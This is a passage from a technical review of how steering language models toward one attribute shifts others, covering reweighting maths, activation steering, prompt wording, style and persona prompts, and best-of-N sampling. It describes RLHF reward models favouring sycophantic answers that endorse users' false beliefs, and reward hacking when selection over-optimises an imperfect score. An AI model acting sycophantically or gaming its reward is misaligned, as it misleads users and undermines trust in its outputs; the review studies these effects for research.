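These covariances are measured across repeated outputs for one prompt, roughly the variation captured by the residuals in the mixed-effects study. For some pairs of attributes, the correlation across these outputs may have the opposite sign from the correlation in human writing. In that case, prompting for a harder text could make it more formal, while selecting the hardest of several rewrites could make it less formal.

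### An illustration with two attributes

A simple case shows how large such side effects can be and what preventing them requires. We measure difficulty $T$ and formality $A$ in standard deviations from the base model's average for one prompt, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho = 0.5$. A plot of many outputs then forms an elliptical cloud, and the average formality at each difficulty lies on a straight line with slope $\rho$.

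Selection that depends only on difficulty changes the mix of easy and hard texts, but not the average formality at each level of difficulty. If it raises average difficulty by $s$, it raises average formality by $\rho s = 0.5s$. In best-of-N sampling, $s$ grows with $N$, but more and more slowly. Stronger selection makes the side effect larger, but its ratio to the gain in difficulty stays at 0.5. The orthogonality of the average movement is $0.5/\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.45$ for any $s$.

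A developer can remove the side effect by rewarding $T - \rho A$ instead of $T$. The covariance of formality with this reward is $\rho - \rho = 0$, so average formality doesn't move. The target still rises, though by less. The new reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and a covariance of $1-\rho^2$ with difficulty, so its correlation with difficulty is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At the same selection strength, meaning the same $N$ or the same KL divergence from the base model, difficulty rises by

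$$\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; s \approx 0.87s$$

The developer thus keeps 87% of the target gain and loses the side effect altogether. With a stronger correlation, the price is higher.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Side effect if the reward is the target alone | Target gain kept if the reward holds the other attribute still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30$s$ | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.50$s$ | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0.80$s$ | 60% |
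| 0.95 | 0.95$s$ | 31% |

The same assumptions make anti-correlated requests harder. Rewarding $T + A$ raises each attribute by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}\;s$, or $0.87s$. Rewarding $T - A$ moves each one in its requested direction by only $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}\;s$, or $0.5s$, because outputs vary less in that direction and there is less variation to select from. This difference resembles the gap in Chang and colleagues' results, although those came from single outputs without selection.

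Real text attributes won't follow this example exactly. Their scores are bounded, formality scores are noisy for short texts, and the correlation probably varies between prompts. If it does, a penalty with a fixed $\rho$ would be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, where it would make outputs less formal than before. The developer also has to know about the untargeted attribute and be able to measure it.

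### A reward that favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance argument to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. Here the target is a good answer, and the untargeted attribute is agreement with the user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. If those people prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will give such answers higher rewards.

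Their main theorem covers reweighting of any strength. In the notation used above,

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[a] - \mathbb{E}_0[a] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(a,\; e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z(\eta)}$$

The derivative above describes the next small step from the model's current state. This formula uses covariances in the base model's outputs to give the total change. For weak reweighting, the two give the same result, and the direction of change depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward.

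Strong reweighting can reverse that direction, because it favours the very highest rewards over the averages. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and always get a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these get 0 while 10% are so charming that they get 3. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.3. With $\eta = 0.5$, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 45%. With $\eta = 2$, it rises to 85%, nearly all of it from the charming minority. A developer who tested only a lightly trained model would expect the wrong result. (The example is invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur.)

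The size of the change also depends on how evenly the base model's answers are split between agreeing and disagreeing with the user. If $q$ is the share that agree, the change is proportional to $q(1-q)$. When the model nearly always corrects a certain mistake, there are few agreeing answers to amplify, so moderate reweighting has little effect.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing answers get higher rewards in practice. They took questions from factual benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken view. Some prompts included a hint like "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and others challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the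 higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then ran best-of-N sampling with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The share of sycophantic answers rose with $N$ on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fell on the others. The theorem predicts this, and the opposite result would have been surprising because the same kind of reward score both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The 30–40% figure is more informative, because it could have been close to zero. But it comes from answers written to specification, and a model's spontaneous answers may have a different spread of rewards.

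The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but a version of the model trained with RL was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version without it. This can happen because large changes on a minority of prompts can outweigh small changes on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

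$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\eta r} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\eta r} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

In the example with the charming answers, a penalty of 0.86 at $\eta = 2$ brings the share of agreeing answers back to 50%. Of all models no more sycophantic than the base model, the one trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty corresponds to subtracting $\rho A$ in the normal example. Shapira and colleagues didn't test it, and it depends on a detector that can distinguish answers that agree with the user from answers that correct the user, even when a model is learning to score well against it.

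### Side effects of activation steering

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. A common way to find a direction for concision is to average the activations on prompts that call for concise answers and subtract the average on prompts that call for the opposite. If adding the direction also changes other behaviours, the user's wording can't be the cause of those changes, although the prompts used to find the direction may have differed in more than concision.

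Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects among 67 behaviours in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. For each behaviour they could steer reliably, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours. They used these ratings to build a cross-effect matrix, a table of how much steering each behaviour changes every other one. Between 33% and 50% of the tested effects were statistically significant. The significant effects had a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points, on a scale that ran from 1 to 4 for most behaviours.

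A single pattern, running from elaborate answers with more examples and explanation to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the matrix's variance. The judge doesn't seem to be the cause, because when it rated unsteered answers, the strongest pattern accounted for only about 10% of the variance. Overlapping definitions don't seem to be the cause either, because pairs of behaviours that practically exclude each other in ordinary answers were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs. So steering makes behaviours move together much more than they do in the model's ordinary output.

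Many effects were also asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among attribute pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Under the covariance rule, weak reweighting can't produce opposite signs, because the covariance of $a$ with $b$ equals that of $b$ with $a$. Activation steering must therefore do something other than make some of the model's usual outputs more frequent, and its side effects may not predict those of best-of-N sampling or RL.

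Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects without steering. Using about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers per model, they learned how activations at one layer relate to activations a few layers later, and which later activations go with each behaviour. They used this to estimate how a steering direction would change the later activations and which behaviours it would affect. For the 10% of effects they predicted would be largest, they got the direction of change right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

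The paper calls side effects "largely predictable", which is generous. Predicted and measured rankings correlated at 0.27 to 0.39, while the measurements were reliable enough to allow about 0.8 to 0.9. Each behaviour's average sensitivity to other steering directions was a better guide to the largest effects than the paper's predictions, but measuring it requires many steering experiments. Simply comparing the angles between steering directions predicted the sign of an effect almost as often as the paper's method, in 66–75% of cases, though it can't cover behaviours without a working direction. The judge's ratings also need more checking. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the agreement met the preset standard for only four.

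### Do the steering results conflict?

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five activation-steering methods on three models, steering them to refuse less, make fewer false claims or show less bias. It used 18 datasets to measure the effects on other behaviours. The summary for general readers on the paper's conference page reports substantial spillover with "no clear pattern".

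Steering against one type of false claim made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones. The size of these shifts is uncertain because the full paper gives up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right, while the abstract on the conference page gives 19% and 21%.

These results are compatible with each model having its own structured matrix. Siu and colleagues looked for regularities that hold across models and steering methods, while Ong and colleagues used one method and made predictions for each model from its own answers. Ong and colleagues too found that safety-related behaviours fit into the pattern differently in Gemma and Qwen. Duan (2026) found a similar result in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, after steering four models along features that a separate network had extracted from their activations.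 Simple statistics of a feature helped to predict its side effects, but the most useful statistic differed between models.

The two studies also measured different things. The main pattern that Ong and colleagues found was a change in the length of open-ended answers. That pattern would hardly appear in the many *SteeringSafety* tests that use multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were consistently among the most affected, while average changes in reasoning scores stayed below 2%, so "no clear pattern" is a little too strong for the data. Siu and colleagues also found that side effects often more than doubled when they stopped excluding steering settings with a high KL divergence from the unsteered model.

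The results would conflict only if the same method had both succeeded and failed at predicting the same effects. Ong and colleagues didn't try to predict changes in political opinions or benchmark scores, so it is unknown whether their method would have predicted that one model would move left and the other right.

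## Prompting: what instructions change besides the target

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so it is the obvious first fix for side effects. A user can name the attributes to change and tell the model to leave the rest alone. Chang and colleagues tried this with 16 models on their four-attribute test. In the main results, every prompt ended with an instruction to change nothing else, and each model had one attempt per request.

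Llama-3.3-70B, the newest of the five Llama models in the study, had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for a program that picks random levels. A program that returned every source text unchanged would also beat random levels, scoring about 0.67 by a rough calculation that assumes the sources are spread evenly over the space. Compared with that estimate, Llama-3.3-70B removed about a third of the distance between source and request. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, with a median error of 0.429.

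Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but the direction of the change hardly improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version of the same model. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of all the models, at 0.718, which means its typical rewrite moved at about 46° to the requested direction. Part of that angle may reflect uneven fulfilment of the requests rather than side effects. Reasoning models such as o3-mini showed the same general pattern.

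The newest of these models, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, came out in spring 2025. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tests later models in a different way, using 2,125 editing tasks in 52 fields. In each task, the model makes an edit and then reverses it, so the final document should match the original. The developers checked the tasks with GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini. Some tasks failed because the prompt was unclear, and the developers repaired some of those prompts by adding instructions about what to preserve. This method exposes damage that survives the reverse edit. It would miss a text that became more formal in the first edit and less formal again in the second, so it can't show whether newer models still make a text more formal when a user only wants it to be more difficult.

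### The same request in different words

Chang and colleagues also tested whether better wording would help. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 2,048 requests in several forms.

| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Direct | The attributes to change, such as "make it longer" and "more formal" |
| Direct + negative | The direct request, plus an order to change nothing else |
| Chain-of-thought | The direct request, plus an order to propose a few concrete edits before rewriting |
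| Instruction-only | A list of edits, such as "Reduce the use of contractions", without the names of the attributes |
| Direct + instructions | The direct request and the list of edits |
| Underspecified | A vague request, such as "make it higher-quality" |

Chang and colleagues took the lists of edits from the model's own answers to the chain-of-thought prompt. They included the underspecified prompt to see how large the error gets when the model has no information about the goal. They also tried a prompt that states the request on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran this scale prompt, the direct prompt, the direct prompt with instructions and the chain-of-thought prompt, each with and without the negative prompt.

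More detailed prompts mostly helped the model change the text by the right amount. Median miscalibration was 0.444 with a list of edits and no negative prompt, compared with 0.667 for the direct request with the negative prompt. Rewording the prompt thus reduced the 8B model's miscalibration about as much as replacing it with the 70B model. Orthogonality improved a little under some prompts, including the direct request with the negative prompt, but it stayed close to 1 for many rewrites under every prompt.

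The fall from 0.667 to 0.444 reflects two changes, because the better prompt included a list of edits and omitted the negative prompt. Chang and colleagues report that both changes tended to reduce miscalibration, but the two medians don't show how much each contributed.

One of the study's sample prompts suggests why a list of edits can improve the amount of change but leave the side effects in place. The user wants a longer, more formal text with less diverse language, so reading difficulty should stay the same. But the first edit listed combines short sentences into longer, more complex ones. If the average sentence grows from 15 to 20 words, the reading grade rises by $0.39 \times 5 \approx 2$, or 0.2 on the rescaled axis. Another edit replaces vague words with more specific ones, which would probably make the vocabulary more diverse, the opposite of what the user wanted. A model that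 follows this list exactly will therefore cause side effects. A better list for this request would not include edits that change sentence length.

### Why "change nothing else" can restrain the wanted edit

The negative prompt in the study reads "You MUST not change anything else about the other parts of the text", and it applies even if the result sounds awkward. Taken literally, it rules out almost every edit, because almost any edit changes something besides the attribute the user named.

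Some edits raise the reading grade without changing the formality score. For example, rewriting the two museum sentences from the opening section as "We got to the museum late and we skipped the café" raises the reading grade from 1.7 to 3.7, keeps the formality score at exactly 50, and adds one word. A model that looked for such edits could make a text harder to read without making it more formal. It has fewer such options when asked for a more informal text, because the formality formula counts parts of speech, so the model has to replace words throughout the text. The phrase "the other parts of the text" could also be read as the other sentences, in which case the safest response is to edit very little.

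Llama-3.1-8B often edited very little. In the two-attribute test, where each request named one attribute, it returned the source text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests. When a prompt asked for a "much more informal" version of a news article about the singer Natalia Kills and included the negative prompt, the model returned the article word for word.

Over the whole test, the model's mean orthogonality was only 0.147, in good part because it changed the texts so little. Its mean miscalibration was 0.986, almost what it would have been if the model had copied every text. Chang and colleagues don't report a version of this test without the negative prompt, so we can't tell how many texts the model would have copied anyway.

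Requests for informality may be hard for models to follow. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) tested prompts for single attributes on nine models. The prompts averaged 99.2 out of 100 for "formal" and 41.5 for "informal". These scores measure success with the target, not side effects, but they are consistent with the copied news article. A model that writes formally by default needs a strong instruction to write informally, and a negative prompt discourages any change.

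A more specific negative prompt might do less harm. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives an example from research on language models as judges, in which researchers needed pairs of sentences that differed in one respect. They asked a model to make a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence supports, "changing nothing else". They also specified that the model could not alter any facts or the register, had to keep the length within a set percentage of the original, and could broaden only one named part of the claim. If the edit would shorten the sentence, the model was to make up the length elsewhere without adding content.

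This prompt makes clear which edits are allowed, and a program can check the length afterward. But the prompt protects only the attributes that the user thinks to list.

Another difficulty with instructions to preserve meaning is that people disagree about what counts as changing it. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) studied everyday requests, such as fixing the grammar of an academic text, each with an added instruction to keep the meaning. The people who checked the rewrites agreed that few changed the meaning, but disagreed about which ones did. *HyperEdit* (2025), which proposes a method for more precise editing, calls the general problem of unwanted changes over-editing and lists it as a known weakness of models trained to follow editing instructions.

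### One style word in a chatbot's prompt

A chatbot has no source text to preserve, and its prompt often describes the desired style in just one word. Cho and colleagues measured how such words affect styles that the prompt doesn't mention.

The study took the style words that appeared at least five times in its survey of research papers and merged those with similar meanings, such as "concise" and "short". This left twelve: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. The study then collected 200 opening messages, half from logs of people using chatbots for tasks, such as "write python function to reverse a sentence", and half from everyday dialogues, such as "Harry, do you like the opera?"

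GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B wrote the replies. The neutral prompt gave only the topic of the conversation. The styled prompts added one sentence, such as "Please be concise in your response", with "concise" replaced by each of the other style words in turn. For every message, a model wrote five replies per style word and one neutral reply.

Qwen3-8B then judged the replies. It compared each styled reply with the neutral reply to the same message and chose which was, for example, more expert, with no ties allowed. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the styled reply, so 50% means that the style word made no difference on average. Twelve words in the prompt and twelve styles to judge give a matrix of 144 win rates. Some of the averages over the three models are below.

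| Style word in the prompt | Style the judge looked for | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Helpful | 23.2% |
| Concise | Expert | 25.6% |
| Concise | Impartial | 44.9% |
| Efficient | Helpful | 33.8% |
| Efficient | Expert | 37.8% |
| Expert | Efficient | 66.0% |
| Expert | Concise | 42.5% |
| Impartial | Empathetic | 40.1% |
| Empathetic | Impartial | 57.6% |

When a developer adds "concise" to a prompt, the judge thus finds the replies less expert than the neutral ones in about three pairs out of four. (For "efficient" and expert, the paper also gives 34.6% elsewhere, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Several effects are asymmetric. For example, "expert" makes replies seem more efficient, but "efficient" makes them seem less expert. The activation-steering results in the previous section had the same kind of asymmetry.

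Averages over the three models hide large differences between them. Style words in the prompt had only weak effects on other styles in GPT-5-mini's replies to task messages, but strong effects in Qwen3-8B's replies to both task messages and everyday conversation. A developer therefore can't assume that a style word's side effects in one model will appear in another. Side effects were generally stronger in everyday conversation, where replies convey fewer facts and can vary more in tone.

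Win rates also measure how often the judge notices a difference, not how large it is. If every concise reply were slightly less expert than its neutral counterpart, a perfect judge would give the concise replies a win rate of 0%. The judge also compares all five styled replies to a message with the same neutral reply, so an unusually good neutral reply lowers the win rates of all five styles. This makes the results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent comparisons.

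### How much is due to length or to the judge?

Differences in reply length probably explain much of the matrix. Replies prompted to be "concise" or "efficient" were longer than the neutral ones in at most 21% of pairs, compared with 71.5% for "outgoing" and 74.6% for "engaging". Longer replies tended to score higher on "friendly" and "empathetic". Language models used as judges are also known to favour long answers, so a short reply may lose on "expert" because it is short.

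Two results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. "Concise" and "efficient" shortened replies about equally often, but their win rates on expert differ by twelve points. "Expert" replies were usually longer than neutral ones, yet the judge found them more efficient in 66% of pairs, so it didn't equate efficiency with brevity. Neither result is conclusive. The length figures count only how often a reply was shorter, and concise replies may have been shorter by a wider margin than efficient ones. A better test would compare concise replies with neutral replies of the same length, but Cho and colleagues don't report one.

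The loss of expertise when a prompt asks for a "concise" answer is also debatable as a side effect, because a shorter answer has to leave something out. If one reply mentions three possible causes of a software error and another mentions eight, a judge comparing them will probably call the longer one more expert, though someone who sees only the short reply may find it competent. Cho and colleagues argue that a concise answer can still read like the work of an expert. This is true of a single answer but harder to show when it is compared with a longer one.

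The judge needs more checking. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and it judged its own replies as well as those of the other two models. Its answers to every question may also reflect a general impression of the reply, which would add links between styles that human readers wouldn't see. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they used short, synthetic conversations and that no real users assessed the replies. The matrix is therefore good evidence that style words change how replies compare on other styles when one model judges them, but it is still unclear how strongly people would notice these changes.

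### Asking for the lost style back

If asking a chatbot to be concise makes it sound less expert, the developer can ask for a reply that is both concise and expert. Cho and colleagues tested this remedy on five pairs of styles in which requesting one style had clearly weakened the other. They also tested a version of activation steering, which added a direction for the weakened style to the model's internal signals.

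The table gives win rates against neutral replies as fractions, so 0.5 means no difference. "Before" is the prompt that requests only the style. The first three pairs come from the Llama model and the last two from Qwen3-8B.

| Requested style, lost style | Requested: before | Both named | Added direction | Lost: before | Both named | Added direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | 0.812 | 0.482 | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.709 | 0.660 |
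| Efficient, helpful | 0.532 | 0.394 | 0.315 | 0.291 | 0.945 | 0.941 |
| Curious, empathetic | 0.822 | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.438 | 0.878 | 0.820 |
| Engaging, impartial | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.948 | 0.304 | 0.484 | 0.474 |
| Polite, efficient | 0.697 | 0.983 | 0.959 | 0.440 | 0.641 | 0.459 |

The lost style recovered at least partly in every pair, but in two pairs the requested style weakened considerably. When expertise recovered, the win rate for concise fell from 0.812 to 0.482 with both styles named, and to 0.367 with the added direction. Efficient replies also became less efficient as they became more helpful. In the other three pairs, the requested style held steady or grew stronger. Curious rose from 0.822 to 0.934 when the prompt also named empathetic, and polite rose from 0.697 to 0.983 when it also named efficient.

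The trade-off appeared in the two pairs where the requested style calls for short replies and the lost style is easier to show in long ones, but it doesn't hold for all style prompts. Politeness and efficiency don't conflict in the same way, since a polite reply can be short.

Adding the word "concise" to a prompt that already contained "expert" had almost no effect on either style. A prompt with only "expert" had win rates of 0.479 for concise and 0.709 for expert, while a prompt with both words had 0.482 and 0.709. A developer who wanted both styles would have done better to state a word limit, which specifies how short the reply should be, although Cho and colleagues didn't try this.

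Reversing the order of the two words did not remove the side effects. This was worth checking because a model might give more weight to whichever word came last.

Other details of the experiment also make the numbers harder to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts in the repair test began with "You are a helpful assistant", while the original style prompts did not. That phrase may partly explain the rise in helpfulness from 0.291 to about 0.94. A prompt with "helpful" as its only style word reached just 0.599, so it is odd that adding "efficient" raised the score further. The paper also gives the wording of one prompt as "concise and expert" in the main text and "concise but expert" in the appendix, where "but" implies that the two styles conflict.

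The description of the added direction is also inconsistent. In the main text, the model still receives the prompt for the requested style, but in the step-by-step algorithm it receives a neutral prompt, with a comment that the style comes from the weights. If the algorithm is right, the model received no instruction to be concise in those runs, and the drop to 0.367 would be unsurprising.

Cho and colleagues also tested adding the direction at three layers and kept the layer with the highest win rate for the lost style, without considering the effect on the requested style. A layer that restored slightly less expertise might have preserved more concision, so the results probably understate how well activation steering can work. For these reasons, the comparison between the two repairs is weaker evidence than the finding that naming both styles can work for some pairs and fail for others.

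### Prompts that assign an expert role

Developers often ask for expertise by giving the model a role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how such roles affect answers. They wrote 1,140 questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some questions asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, and others asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

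GPT-4o mini answered every question under four conditions. The baseline prompt assigned no role, and a generic prompt named an expert in the field. The other two conditions used one of 38 longer role descriptions. In one, a program chose the description by its numerical similarity to the question. In the other, the program produced a shortlist and another model, Gemini Flash, picked the best match. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities and was not told which prompt had produced them.

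| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.054 |
| Generic expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.052 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 | 3.986 |
| Role chosen from shortlist | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.005 |

All three expert prompts made answers deeper and less clear. With a role from the shortlist, depth rose by 0.285 points and clarity fell by 0.346. Answers with role descriptions were also substantially longer, though Xiao and colleagues give no figures. They found that the extra text was often caveats, technical terms and structured recommendations.

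An overall score hides nearly all of this. The reported averages over the six qualities were 4.390 without a role and 4.382 with one from the shortlist.

Part of the loss of clarity may come from the model following instructions rather than from a side effect, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the longer role descriptions to encourage professional terminology. The generic prompt is a better test because it only named a kind of expert. It produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and about half of the loss in clarity, so a job title alone is enough to make answers harder to follow. Unlike the longer descriptions, the generic prompt also lowered the safety score slightly.

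Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. On the 850 requests for advice, answers with a role from the shortlist averaged 4.403 and those without a role averaged 4.376. On the 284 requests for an explanation, answers with a role scored lower, averaging 4.319 compared with 4.435 without one. A worried patient may benefit from a cardiologist's caution, but someone who wants to understand inflation gets more jargon. These differences are small, and they depend on how much weight the average gives to each quality.

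The scores also come from one answering model, released in 2024, and one judge, which may have given higher depth scores for technical terms and caveats. The fall in clarity is harder to explain by a judge's bias toward long answers, since the longer answers scored worse on clarity. It also fits the results of Cho and colleagues, whose "expert" replies were usually longer than neutral ones and seemed less concise. In both studies, asking for expertise also made answers longer.

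## Best-of-N sampling: selecting outputs with fewer side effects

Running the same prompt again usually produces a different output, which may be better, because the model samples its words at random. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ outputs independently and keeps the one with the best score. Chang and colleagues keep the output with the smallest steering error, so an unrequested rise in formality makes a rewrite less likely to be chosen.

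Best-of-$N$ sampling can only return a text that is among its $N$ draws, so it can multiply a text's probability by at most $N$. If a rewrite turns up once in 10,000 draws, best-of-128 will return it at most 1.3% of the time, however good it is.

Best-of-N sampling selects only for what the score measures, but other attributes also shift if they are correlated with the score. Adding those attributes to the score prevents this, but makes acceptable texts rarer. Suppose each attribute independently lands close enough to the request in 30% of draws. With two attributes, 9% of draws are acceptable, and four draws have a 31% chance of including at least one acceptable text. With four attributes, only 0.8% of draws are acceptable, and that chance falls to 3% with four draws and is 65% even with 128.

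### How far selection can move the output

The table shows the effect of selection if the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution. The second column gives the selected output's average score, in standard deviations above the model's average.

| $N$ | Average score of the best output | KL formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
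| 128 | 2.6 | 3.86 | 99% |

Each doubling of the number of draws helps less than the one before. Going from 4 to 8 draws adds 0.39 standard deviations, and going from 64 to 128 adds 0.25. These standard deviations measure how much the outputs for a single prompt differ, so if a model's rewrites are similar to each other, even a gain of 2.6 standard deviations may be a small change.

The win rate is how often the selected output beats one fresh draw on the score used for selection. Each of the $N+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best, so the selected output wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. Repeated or tied outputs can only lower this rate.

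The third column comes from the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which many papers give as the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base model. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) As shown earlier, selection multiplies the probability of an output whose score is at percentile $u$ (from 0 to 1) by $N u^{N-1}$ if there are no repeats or ties. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. The average of $\log u$ over those outputs is $-1/N$, so

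$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(N u^{N-1})\big] = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Real models do produce the same output more than once, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N sampling returns the bad one only if all $N$ draws are bad, which has probability $1/2^N$. With many draws, the good output's probability approaches 1, which is only double its original value. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 3.86 for 128 draws and keeps growing with $N$. The same limit applies to a pass-fail test that half of a model's outputs pass, because extra draws are useless once one has passed.

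The formula is nearly exact if every output is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that when no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. Any one rewrite of a few hundred words usually has a tiny probability, so the formula suits most rewriting tasks. It may be too high for a model that often copies its source, because the copy then has a high probability.

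The divergence also limits side effects. If an untargeted attribute is normally distributed in the base model's outputs, a KL divergence of $K$ allows its average to shift by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is 1.13 for best-of-4 and 2.78 for best-of-128. Selection shifts the score itself by almost as much. This guarantee is weak, because a shift of even one standard deviation in formality could be noticeable.

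### Results on the four-attribute test

Chang and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with Llama-3.1-8B for six values of $N$ from 4 to 128, using the direct request with the negative prompt. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Min-p sampling with a value of 0.2 excluded any token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one, and a frequency penalty of 0.1 made a token less likely each time it appeared.

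These settings affect which rewrites are available to select from. The min-p rule keeps the text fluent, but it also removes unlikely word choices that might have led to unusual rewrites. The frequency penalty favours a more diverse vocabulary, which is one of the four attributes in the test, so it may itself cause a side effect. In its usual form, it subtracts 0.1 from a token's log-probability score for each earlier use. After twenty uses of "the", the odds of another one, relative to a word not yet used, have fallen by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

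With four draws, the 8B model had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 in a single attempt. Its median orthogonality was 0.673, also lower than the best single-attempt result, 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. The typical selected rewrite still moved at an angle of about 42° to the requested direction.

Beyond $N = 4$, each doubling of $N$ lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031, so after five doublings, at 128 draws, the median error was still at least 0.249. If all of that error were in reading difficulty, the text would miss the requested level by about two and a half school grades.

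Best-of-4 requires 8,192 rewrites for the whole test, and best-of-128 requires 32 times as many. One pass through the test took about half a GPU-hour with the smallest models. Best-of-128 used at most about 16 times that compute to generate 128 times the text, probably because the software processes many rewrites for the same prompt together.

### What selection had to improve, and what it revealed

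Part of this improvement was guaranteed because Chang and colleagues used steering error both to choose the rewrites and to evaluate them, and the smallest of four errors can't be larger than their average.

The scoring rule also used the coordinates of the request, whereas the models received only words such as "longer". If Llama-3.1-8B tended to make texts only a little longer, selection could favour the draws that added more. GPT-4.1's outputs weren't selected this way, so its higher error doesn't show that it is worse at rewriting.

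The comparison with single attempts is also complicated because those attempts used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Moving from one attempt to best-of-4 therefore changed both the decoding method and the number of draws. The comparisons between 4 and 128 draws don't have this problem.

The lower errors show that Llama-3.1-8B can produce better rewrites. If it had raised formality by the same amount every time it made a text harder, none of the 128 draws would have avoided the side effect. The small gain from each doubling of N suggests that very good rewrites are rare, and the output selected in best-of-128 comes, on average, from roughly the top 1% of draws. Chang and colleagues took this as a reason to try fine-tuning, which could make such rewrites common.

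The lower orthogonality suggests that better calibration wasn't the only reason the steering error fell. But orthogonality in this test also includes uneven fulfilment of the three requested changes, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from fewer side effects.

With more draws, best-of-N sampling also has more chances to select an unrelated text that happens to have the right coordinates. Chang and colleagues checked for this and found that at least 2,046 of the 2,048 selected rewrites were valid for every $N$ from 4 to 128.

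### When the score is only an estimate

Few users could describe the text they want as a set of coordinates, so developers often score outputs with a reward model instead. These scores are only estimates of how good an output is, and selecting too strongly for high scores can make outputs worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring output among many is likely to be one the reward model has overrated.

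Best-of-N sampling can improve quality even when the score overrates the outputs it selects. Suppose scores and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7. Best-of-128 then raises the average score by 2.6 standard deviations and average quality by $0.7 \times 2.6 \approx 1.8$ standard deviations, and both keep rising with $N$. More draws lower quality only if the score is especially misleading among the outputs it rates highest.

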